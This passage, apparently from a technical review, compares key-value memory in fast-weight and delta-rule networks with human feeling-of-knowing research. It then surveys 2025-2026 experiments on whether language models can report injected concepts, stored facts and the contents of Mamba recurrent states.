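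In the earlier example, the state is [[5,0],[5,3]] just after the network has written (5,5) under (1,0). If the selector leaves all entries unchanged, e is about (0.71, 0.71), and the value-side read gives (7.07, 2.12). This is mostly the key (1,0), with some of the other item's key mixed in. The new pair alone would give (7.07, 0). Correcting the difference with γ = 1 changes the state to [[5,−1.5],[5,1.5]]. The value-side read now returns a multiple of (1,0), and the key (1,0) still returns (5,5), but the key (0,1) returns (−1.5, 1.5) instead of (0,3).

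At full strength, the correction allows an exact lookup of the newest item's key, but it also changes an older value. The real network uses a γ below 1, and later writes disturb the result. Qian and colleagues say that a value-side read doesn't generally recover keys. They use the read to reorganise where the state keeps related values, hoping to reduce redundancy and interference.

The read still needs a value as its cue, and the network uses the result only to adjust the state. The network's output still comes from a key-side query, so the model can report its keys no more directly than an ordinary delta-rule network can.

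## The claim that values can be reported and keys cannot, 2025

A delta-rule network outputs values in response to queries, and its keys never reach the output. In 2025, Gershman and colleagues argued that human memory has a similar limitation. They made three claims:

- People forget mostly because retrieval fails, not because the memory is gone.
- The brain represents keys and values separately, with keys that are easy to tell apart and values that preserve content.
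- People use keys to recall values but cannot recall the keys themselves.

Gershman and colleagues make a strong claim when they say that keys cannot be recalled, because they count being able to report any aspect of a key as recalling it. They call the connections they draw between brains and key-value networks speculative.

### Forgetting as failed retrieval

One experiment they cite is Shiffrin's from 1970, in which people studied a series of lists and then had to recall the one before the most recent. Their performance depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the list that followed it. If new words pushed old ones out of memory, a longer following list should have impaired recall more. In a 2020 experiment by Berens and colleagues, people learned a location for each word in a set. After longer delays they could recall fewer locations, but they recalled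 those as precisely as before.

Gershman and colleagues also trained a small network to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1, then T-shirts from trousers. Training on the clothes cut its accuracy on the digits from about 99 percent to about 9 percent. Each layer's weights equal its initial weights plus a sum of grids, one for each training step. Each grid combines the layer's input, which is the key, with the error signal, which is the value. When the researchers amplified the grids from the digit training, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

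They conclude that such layers never forget their training inputs. This is true of the list of training steps but not of the weights alone, because different lists can add up to the same matrix. The final weights don't show which part came from the digits, so amplifying that part requires a separate record, such as copies of the weights from before and after the digit training. The claim also fails for a delta-rule state, where no cue can retrieve a value after a full-strength overwrite.

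### Knowing without recalling

Gershman and colleagues support their claim about keys with cases in which people judge that they know something they can't produce. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, a person feels sure of knowing a word but can't say it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) describes part of the classic study of this state, by Brown and McNeill (1966). Participants reported partial information about the missing word. The experimenters then revealed the word they had intended and asked whether it was the one the participant had been looking for. If it wasn't, they checked the partial information against the participant's own word, when the participant could recall it. The participants were reporting pieces of the value, so the state isn't a clear example of knowing without retrieving.

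Hart (1965) introduced a way to measure the feeling of knowing. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) illustrate it with the question "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" A person who can't recall the answer judges whether they would recognise it, then chooses from Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In later studies, these judgements predicted recognition better than chance, though far from perfectly.

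Hart's explanation was an internal monitor that directly detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat compares this to the directory of a computer disk, which lists file names separately from the files' contents. A person who could read such a directory could list what their memory holds. Gershman and colleagues propose a weaker mechanism that compares the query with the stored keys and treats a good match as a sign that an answer exists. This could happen without the person retrieving the answer or being able to list the keys.

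Part of their evidence is Reder's (1987) finding that people could judge whether they knew the answer to a trivia question faster than they could give it. But a quick judgement could also come from a brief, incomplete search, as Koriat suggests.

Other experiments changed how familiar the question was. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes several. Reder had people judge the frequency of words, some of which later appeared in trivia questions. This made people feel more often that they knew the answers, but they were no more likely to recall or recognise them. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter showed people arithmetic problems and asked them to decide quickly whether they knew the answer or would have to work it out. After practising 25 + 39, people were more likely to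 claim that they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had never seen.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, changed the cue and the answer separately. People learned pairs of words, a cue and an answer, and for some pairs they had to generate the answer instead of reading it. They had already rated half the cues for pleasantness in an earlier task. Generating the answers improved recall but left feelings of knowing unchanged, while rating the cues strengthened those feelings without improving recall. A later experiment with general knowledge questions gave a less clear result, since exposure to either the cue or the answer strengthened the feeling.

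Gershman and colleagues suggest that a familiar cue matches the stored keys better overall, without being more likely to match the right one.

### Koriat's account

Koriat proposed that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it, because they have no separate way to check what is in memory. Even a failed attempt brings up fragments, related words and other clues. The feeling of knowing gets stronger as more clues come to mind and as they come more easily. People can't directly tell which clues are right, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

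Koriat tested this with four-letter nonsense strings such as TLBN. People memorised a string, reported as many letters as they could remember, and judged whether they would recognise the whole string. Their confidence rose with both the number of correct letters they reported and the number of wrong ones. The judgements still predicted recognition, with an average correlation of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in rank. The total number of letters reported, right or wrong, predicted it about equally well, at 0.58. According to Koriat, the judgements are accurate because most of what comes to mind in an ordinary memory test is correct.

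The feeling of knowing misleads people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. In one of Koriat's studies, Israeli participants had to name the US state where Yale University is. None got it right, and 42 percent gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45 percent on average, but only 8 percent recognised it. No one answered a similar question about the College of William and Mary, and people correctly felt that they didn't know.

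### Evidence that separates the accounts

Both accounts reject Hart's monitor, but they differ on whether the feeling of knowing comes from the cue before retrieval or from what retrieval brings up. The results with nonsense strings favour Koriat's account, because the strings should have differed little in familiarity, yet wrong letters still raised confidence. The best support for cue familiarity is a 1997 study by Schunn and colleagues. They gave people too little time to find the answers to arithmetic problems, and feelings of knowing still rose with earlier exposure to the problems.

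Schwartz and Metcalfe's result counts against the idea that people sense the correct answer, but it is less decisive against Koriat's account, in which feelings of knowing depend on the total amount of content, including wrong answers. In a 1993 experiment by Metcalfe and colleagues, familiar cues also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong, so either cue familiarity or the amount of content could explain why their feelings of knowing were stronger.

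Koriat and Levy-Sadot varied how familiar a question's subject was and how many candidate answers came to mind. One set of four questions asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake*, then asked the same about a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can think of more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions had more candidate answers. Forty students estimated their chance of picking the right answer out of four, on a scale from 25 to 100 percent. Their estimates averaged 49 percent for familiar subjects and 33 percent for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45 percent for questions with many candidates and 38 percent for those with few, and this difference appeared mainly when the subject was familiar.

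In a pretest, people were somewhat more likely to answer correctly when a question had many candidate answers, so real knowledge may explain part of the difference. Knowledge can't explain why the difference was greater for familiar subjects, because the pretest gap was larger for unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, the pattern appeared when people delayed their judgements but not when they judged immediately. Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that both accounts are partly right. A familiar cue produces an early feeling of knowing and starts a search, and whatever the search brings up then adds to the feeling.

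None of these experiments tests whether people can report a key. Participants couldn't produce the answer, which is a value, and they could read the familiar part of the question off the page. Gershman and colleagues trace the idea of a key to the "pointers" of Koriat and Lieblich (1977), but those pointers were word definitions that the experimenters presented, so they were cues. The experiments are good evidence that people can judge what they know without fully retrieving it, but much weaker evidence that keys cannot be reported. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is hard to test because a value may contain some of the same information as its key.

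### From separate keys to a merged matrix

A network can match keys without retrieving values only if the match registers somewhere in the network before retrieval. Gershman and colleagues describe such a network, in which each item has its own hidden unit. The weights leading into the unit store the key and the weights leading out store the value, so the unit's activity measures the match. A transformer likewise computes a match score for every row of its cache before it blends the values.

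Multiplying a fast-weight matrix S by a query finds the match and retrieves the content in a single step, so the only sign of a match is the content that comes back, whether or not it is correct. In this respect the matrix is closer to Koriat's account than to key matching. Koriat thought his account fit neural-network models of memory better than a filing-cabinet model.

The algebra doesn't rule out reporting keys. Kosko's backward read retrieves keys from values. The slow weights also compute each key and its value from the same token, so a value may be enough to identify the word that supplied its key.

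### Response strength

The simplest familiarity signal in such a matrix is the length of the vector it returns. Suppose the network has stored n items by plain addition, and that all keys and values are random vectors of length 1 with d entries. As in the older matrix memories, crosstalk from n items has a typical length of √(n/d), and an unstored key returns nothing else. A stored key returns its own value plus crosstalk from the other n − 1 items, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up because random vectors are nearly at right angles. The typical lengths are therefore

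- unstored key: √(n/d)
- stored key: √(1 + (n−1)/d).

The table gives the results for d = 128, with estimates of how often a threshold midway between the two lengths would misclassify a key.

| Items stored | Length for an unstored key | Length for a stored key | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.03 | practically none |
| 128 | 1.0 | 1.4 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,024 | 2.8 | 3.0 | about 1 in 3 |

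The signal works well in a lightly loaded matrix and is still useful at 128 items, but the threshold has to change with the load. A length of 1.0 means a key is almost certainly stored if the matrix holds 8 items, and probably not stored if it holds 128.

Cues that resemble stored keys also cause false alarms. With 8 items in the matrix, a query made of four stored keys in equal parts, scaled to length 1, returns half of each of the four values. The combined length is about 1.02, almost the same as for a stored key. Similarly, familiar numbers made a new problem feel known in the arithmetic experiment, but the similarity doesn't show that the brain uses such a matrix.

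With the delta rule, the length of the returned vector eventually stops indicating whether a key was stored. Full-strength writes replace old content, so the state stops growing after many random writes, even without decay. An unstored key then returns a vector of length 1 on average, the same length as the vector returned by the key just written. A later layer would have to judge by direction instead, for instance by checking whether the vector resembles one known value or a mixture of many.

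Even a useful difference in length may not reach later layers. Irie and Gershman note that fast-weight networks typically keep the transformer's layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. If such a step acts directly on the matrix's output, it removes differences in length and preserves only direction.

### The normaliser as a key-match signal

Early linear attention computed a match z·φ(q) without using values, where z is the normaliser. But dividing the output by this number removes the information about the match.

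Suppose the network has stored only the value (2,1), under the key (3,−3). The query (3,−3) gives a match of about 16, and the query (−3,3) gives about 0.4. After the division, both return exactly (2,1). With a single item in memory, every query returns the same value, however poor the match. Softmax attention hides a poor match in the same way.

Even before the division, the normaliser is a weaker signal than response strength because it has only d numbers, while the matrix has d². With the same random keys and no φ, the total match is about 1 for a stored key and about 0 for an unstored key, each with crosstalk of about √(n/d). A threshold of one half would misclassify about 2% of keys with 8 items in memory and about 30% with 128. The real φ makes every match positive, so the total also rises as the text gets longer. Among queries whose transformed vectors have equal length, the total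 is highest for the one whose vector points in the direction of the average transformed key, even if the network stored nothing under that query.

Many later networks have no normaliser and use decay or adjustable write strengths to control the size of the state, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their work on fast weight attention.

Dropping the normaliser could make a key-match signal easier to report. If the slow weights set one entry of every value to 1, the corresponding row of S becomes the sum of the keys. Multiplying S by a query then returns the content, with the total key match in that entry. A normaliser would divide this total by itself, so the entry would always be 1. A network could therefore carry the signal to its output, but this doesn't show that training leads any network to do so.

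### Which questions the matrix can support

Mathematically, a fast-weight matrix can be used to answer "what goes with X?" as long as X produces a suitable query and crosstalk is low enough to pick out the right value. It can also be used to answer "do you hold anything about X?", but only under narrower conditions. The strength of the response indicates whether anything is stored about X only if the values have similar lengths, the load is known and the cue doesn't resemble several stored keys at once. Adding the same constant entry to every value removes the need for similar lengths, but the other two conditions remain. Even when these conditions are met, the network needs later layers that use the signal.

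Neither signal helps much in answering "What do you hold?", because both require a query for some particular X. At most they indicate how much the matrix holds. If an unrelated cue returns a vector of length 0.25 from a matrix with 128 columns, the formula for unstored keys gives about 8 items, assuming plain addition and vectors of length 1. Fewer items with longer values could produce the same length.

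The evidence from people concerns only the question about X. People can judge better than chance whether they know an answer without producing it, but they make predictable mistakes when the question is familiar or brings wrong answers to mind. The experiments gave every participant a question to judge, so they don't show whether a feeling of knowing could help anyone list what they remember.

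## What language models report about their internal states, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can change a language model's internal state and check whether its answers reflect the change, whereas psychologists who study the feeling of knowing have to infer what a person's memory holds. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with transformers, where information about an earlier internal state can reach a later answer only through the text or the key-value cache.

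### Criteria for introspection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed four criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets all of them:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
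3. Internality: the influence runs inside the network. A model that infers something is wrong by reading its own strange replies doesn't qualify.
4. Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact that it is in the state before it puts that fact into words.

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with an example in which a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating its neurons for the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", a normal way to answer the question, and then add "love" because the stimulation has made that word the most likely to come next. The answer is true and has an internal cause, but nothing in the network represented the fact that the model was having this thought.

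The fourth criterion distinguishes between two questions a user might ask about a model's memory. The model can answer "what goes with X?" by retrieving the value stored under X and printing it, which translates the content directly into words. To answer "do you hold anything about X?", it has to turn the result of the lookup into a yes or a no. Lindsey used yes-or-no questions for a similar reason, though he regards them as only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

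### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment plants a concept in the network's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer:

1. He recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector for that word's concept. He did this for 50 random words.
2. A prompt explained that a researcher might inject thoughts, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.
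3. He added the concept vector to one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A success had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the detection before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one. Models that had only been pretrained on raw text gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. One failed answer denied detecting the injected word, "ocean", but still mentioned it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

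The injection produced no extra yes answers on unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so it did not simply push the model towards "yes". The wording of the question mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the share of affirmative answers rose from 20 to 42 percent under injection, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In this experiment the injection was still running while the model answered, so it tests reports about a present state, not about memory. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing memory. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to write that. Opus 4.1 normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently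 depended on earlier activations, which satisfies grounding. But the answer was false, since the model had never chosen the word, so a report can accurately reflect the contents of a memory and still be wrong about the past.

### A change that only the cache carries

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injected concept after the injection had stopped. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While the model processed a fixed first exchange, they added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42, which altered the cached keys and values. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the altered cache entries could change the answer.

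Researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of collecting written answers. With a plain question, the probability was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, it picked "programming" 99.9 percent of the time when that was the right answer, "death" 89 percent and "truth" 86 percent, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly. These figures come from a layer near the end of the network, before the final output. Choosing from a list tests recognition, so the results don't show that the model could have named the concept unaided.

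### How far the question acts as the cue

The words of a prompt shape the queries that a transformer uses to read its cache, so the document could have worked as a better cue. It could also have acted later, by changing what the network does with information that the plain question had already retrieved.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, a tool that converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. Even with the plain question, signs of the injection appeared in later layers and then weakened in the last few, so the model had retrieved the information from the cache, but most of it didn't reach the output. The document also increased the information that the model's choice among nine concepts carried about the injected one, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17, which a greater readiness to answer "yes" can't explain.

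However, prompts could score well without describing the injection correctly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging the rates of correct answers on injected and untouched trials, so chance is 50 percent, and the prompt with the document above scored about 70 percent. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient scored 68 percent with no document and 84 percent with meaningless filler text, the highest score. Prompts that wrongly described the injection as a change to the model's weights scored about as well as correct ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered the score from 75 to 38 percent.

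So wording has a large effect, but it doesn't act like a key that fits one stored item. Some of the effect may be due to uncertainty. Injection also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, the answers to those questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

### Immediate, delayed and spontaneous reports

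Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found almost no ability to report changes to their internal activity. He altered the activity, for example by zeroing it, rescaling it or adding noise, and compared the models' answers with those from sham runs in which he changed nothing.

His main score is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run looks more like a detection than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. A useless report scores 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the score was about 0.5007. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, and Mistral almost always answered that something had.

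The activations did contain enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish altered runs from sham runs, with 96 percent accuracy in Qwen and 75 percent in Mistral. After extra training on this one task, a version of Qwen answered correctly in all 100 altered and 100 sham trials. This worked only for changes at the place in the network used in training. Transformers can therefore learn to make such reports, although these models had not learned to do so without the extra training.

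The ordinary Qwen model's confidence ratings carried some information about the alterations. It always answered "no change", but its average confidence was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. This resembles the result with the plain question in *Latent Introspection*, where a small difference in probability would not have shown in the written answers. The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. However, Ferrara's alterations were also of a different kind, since most had no meaning that a model could name.

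Ferrara planned three tracks that vary when and how the question is asked. The scores in the table are d′, another measure of discrimination, which is 0 at chance. The specially trained model scored 5.15.

| Track | What the design called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | question directly after the alteration | d′ = 0.017 over 508 pairs |
| Delayed | task first, question in a later turn | no delay took place; hiding the task and the model's answer gave d′ = 0.026 over 605 pairs |
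| Spontaneous | an invitation to reflect, with no mention of a change | 1,344 measurements, no complete pair to compare |

The delayed track therefore tested the effect of hiding text, and its result is not evidence about how a report fades with time. The spontaneous track provided no evidence on whether models volunteer reports about altered states, because the open-ended remarks it elicited could not be matched into pairs of altered and sham runs. This gap matters for cue-only memory because the spontaneous track was the only one in which models were not asked about the change.

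### Monitoring, anomalies and stored facts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that positive results such as Lindsey's don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce, which they call privileged access. The network must also contain second-order representations, which are representations of its other representations.

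Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations and showed that the model could learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the word vectors of the input, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did, so the model may just have learned a pattern in the sentences.

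Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were always true together. Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered the activations. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The success of incorrect descriptions in *Latent Introspection* also suggests that a model may detect only that something is odd and cannot tell which kind of interference caused it.

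Singh and colleagues set demanding conditions, which a report can fail even when it is accurate. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some vector exceeded a certain length, and be right every time without monitoring anything as such. A network that turned the response strength of a fast-weight matrix into "yes, I hold something about X" would be following a similar rule. It would fail their second condition, but its answer would still be useful to someone who only wanted to know whether the memory held anything about X.

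A model may also produce a self-report by retrieving a stored fact, without monitoring its internal state. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give random weights to different features when making choices. The models then reported those weights accurately, but Plunkett's team noted that the reports might reflect stored self-knowledge. A model could recall that it cares about a washing machine's noise the same way it recalls that Paris is the capital of France.

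### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection about anomalies by arguing that detecting an internal anomaly is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They labeled ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one or none of them, and asked the model to give the affected token's label or answer "none". They counted only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own earlier words as evidence.

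Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 66 percent of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 44 percent, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10 percent. On prompts with no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 88, 89 and 63 percent of trials, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the test used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round.

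The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. A head is one of several lookup units that work in parallel in an attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. By copying the outputs of heads from one run into another, they found two groups:

- 32 gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all. Restoring their outputs to the values from an untouched run makes "none" more likely.
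- One or two router heads in a later layer help to select the position. After an injection, they attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another candidate, the model's most frequent answer became the new position.

Zou and colleagues show that an altered state can cause a report, partly through a lookup among the separate entries of the cache. When they put the concept words in the text instead of injecting anything, the models' accuracy at naming the position stayed low, so the words alone don't explain the correct answers. This doesn't resolve the problem raised by the gaslight result, though, because a model that names the wrong position has still reported an injection that never happened.

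The two groups of heads don't show whether the process is second-order. Singh and colleagues had asked for evidence of a monitoring process that can be separated from ordinary processing. Gate and router heads separate detecting something from locating it, but a simple anomaly detector could also have a separate part for each task.

### When a report shares its cause with the behaviour

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) partly answer the objection about stored facts in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines, with hidden weights for price, noise and three other attributes. Training never included statements of these weights or questions about them. The researchers worked out from the model's choices which weights it actually used, and asked it to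 report them in separate conversations.

The model's choices matched the intended weights long before its reports matched its choices. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

To see why, Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer. In the later model, preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network, which may be early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal answers to use them. They then scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting in 32 pairs of models that each learned one new character. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in models with accurate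 reports and 0.08 in the others.

A report of a stored fact can thus be grounded, if it draws on the same stored preference that drives the choices. This answers the worry that the model has only learned a separate description of itself. It doesn't show monitoring, because the preferences sit in trained weights and a character's name cues each report. Some of the difference in similarity might come from longer training, because all 32 accurate models started from the later version and all 32 inaccurate ones from the earlier version.

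### The first token as a cue

The experiments described above ask models about themselves. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary trivia questions to test whether models store answers that they fail to produce. The method comes from studies of people in the tip-of-the-tongue state, who often find a missing word once they hear its first sound. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue.

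The models in these tests learned the facts in training, so the knowledge is stored in slow weights. The results therefore show how a cue can matter for stored information in general, but they don't measure what a fast-weight matrix can return.

The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, for the second-smallest and the largest Gemma-3 model. It excludes one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

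| Model | No cue | First token supplied | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 23.9% | 52.5% | 38% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.0% | 92.2% | 54% |

The small model gains more points from the cue because it makes more errors, but the cue corrects a larger share of the big model's errors. Across 16 models and three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers, but it also made some right answers wrong.

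### How much is guessing

A first token is also a hint, and someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues found that a random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and that a plausible but wrong first token also lowered it in two Llama models. These results rule out the idea that any first token would help, but they don't rule out guessing, because a wrong hint would also mislead a guesser.

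A better test is whether the model can reach the answer without the cue. The researchers let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Of the errors that the cue corrected, Llama-3.1-8B also solved 77 percent this way, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 62 percent. For the remaining 23 and 38 percent, the test gives no independent evidence that the model had stored the answer. These shares are only a rough estimate of how often the models guessed, because one of 16 attempts can succeed by luck, and reasoning can fail to reach a stored answer.

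Sok and colleagues also compared right and wrong hints, matched for how probable the model had found them. They chose questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices, and paired those with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. They tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. If the model used the token only as a hint, it should continue both with equal confidence. Four models continued more confidently from the right first token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

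This is good evidence that the weights contain something specific to the question and its answer, though it could be a weak association rather than a complete fact. In the other 33 to 40 percent of cases, the wrong start did at least as well. Sok and colleagues call this preference "recognition", but it is a difference in probabilities that they measured from outside, not something the models reported.

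A program could in principle supply its own cues by trying every possible first character. Sok and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B with 36 characters and selected the answer in which the model was most confident. For two thirds of the questions, at least one start led to a correct answer. Yet the search gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that develops several partial answers at once. The model was usually more confident in the start it already preferred, so its confidence did not reliably identify the correct answers.

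## Reading and reporting a recurrent state, 2026

The trivia experiments tested facts in slow weights, and most of the introspection experiments tested transformers, which keep a cache. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, studied a different case, the fixed-size memory of recent text in the Mamba family of language models. They used an outside tool to read words from the memory. In a separate test, they planted a word there and checked whether the model could name it.

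### The Jacobian lens

The tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July 2026 for transformers. At each token position, a transformer has a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts this vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to a middle layer's vector before it applies that matrix:

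1. The researchers run the model on a thousand ordinary texts.
2. They compute how much a small increase in each entry of a middle layer's vector changes the final vector, at the same position and at later ones. These rates form a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. They average the matrices over all positions and texts.
4. To read a new vector, they multiply it by the average matrix and convert the result into word scores. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

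Suppose raising one entry by 0.1 raises the score of "lemon" by 0.3 in a recipe and by 0.1 in a news report. The rates are 3 and 1, and the lens uses their average, 2. Effects that depend on a particular text mostly average out, leaving the vector's general tendency to make the model say a word now or later.

This tendency matters for self-reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split concept vectors into a part built from a few lens directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

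The readout also depends on the task. When the model had to name the part of speech of a passage's next word, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. When it only had to give the next word, "adjective" didn't appear, although the word it gave was still an adjective.

### How a Mamba state differs from a delta-rule state

A Mamba layer updates a fixed-size state at every token. In Mamba-2, the update amounts to linear attention with decay:

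Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ.

The decay αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the slow weights compute from the current input. The output also includes a term that comes from the current input without passing through the state.

Suppose Mamba-2 writes (5,5) under the key (1,0) into the state [[2,0],[1,3]] with a decay of 0.5. It halves the old state and adds the new item, which gives [[6,0],[5.5,1.5]]. Reading with the key then returns (6,5.5), the new value plus half the old one. After a full-strength write in Gated DeltaNet, the same read returns exactly (5,5).

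Unlike the delta-rule models that *DeltaLog* (2026) describes, Mamba-2 doesn't consult its previous state to work out what to write, so its old items fade together, whatever the later keys are. Results from Mamba may therefore not carry over to delta-rule networks. After an overwrite, an outside reader may still find a trace of the old value in a Mamba-2 state when a delta-rule state has lost it. (Mamba-1 and Mamba-3 use other forms of the update, so Mamba-2 is the closest match to the matrices discussed so far.)

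### A lens for the state

To extend the lens, Wang and Reid treat the state as one long vector, so [[2,0],[1,3]] would become (2,0,1,3). They average each entry's effect on the model's final vector across 1,000 Wikipedia passages. One version of the lens includes effects that pass through later states, and another includes only what the layer reads from the state at the current position.

The version of the lens limited to the current position shows how it can read a state without being given a query, because the fitting texts supply the queries. During fitting, every effect of the state on the output passes through the query at that position. Applying the lens to a new state is therefore equivalent to reading the state with every query from the fitting texts, using the rates measured in those texts to calculate each result's effect on the output, and averaging the effects. The lens combines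 queries from up to 111,000 positions, with up to 111 usable positions in each passage.

The researchers checked the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. One prompt is about what lies north of the US state that has the Space Needle, and Mamba-2 has to locate the Space Needle to answer "Canada". In one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the end.

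Across six types of task, the state lens found such intermediate concepts in Mamba-2 more reliably than the residual-stream lens. On arithmetic, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual-stream lens 0.460, where 1 means the lens always ranks the right concept first. Scrambling the order of the state's entries lowered the state lens's score on multi-step questions from 0.557 to 0.021, so the concepts came from the state and not just from the lens.

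But the lens also misses things. Mamba-2 correctly gave 5 as the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, although "May" never entered the state lens's top 100. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Eighty words

Wang and Reid measured how much earlier text could still be read from a state by telling each model to remember a list, then giving it 80 words. One list had 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. After each word, they counted how many of the words so far appeared among the lens's top five in at least one layer. For one list in Mamba-3, the count was 6 after 20 words, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after 80. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the lists.

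A second method looks for up to 25 vocabulary words whose directions, added together with positive weights, best reproduce the lens's output. Every listed word counts, no matter how small its weight.

| Model | Earlier words in the top five | Earlier words by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 7.5 | 18.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.7 | 18.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 5.9 | – |
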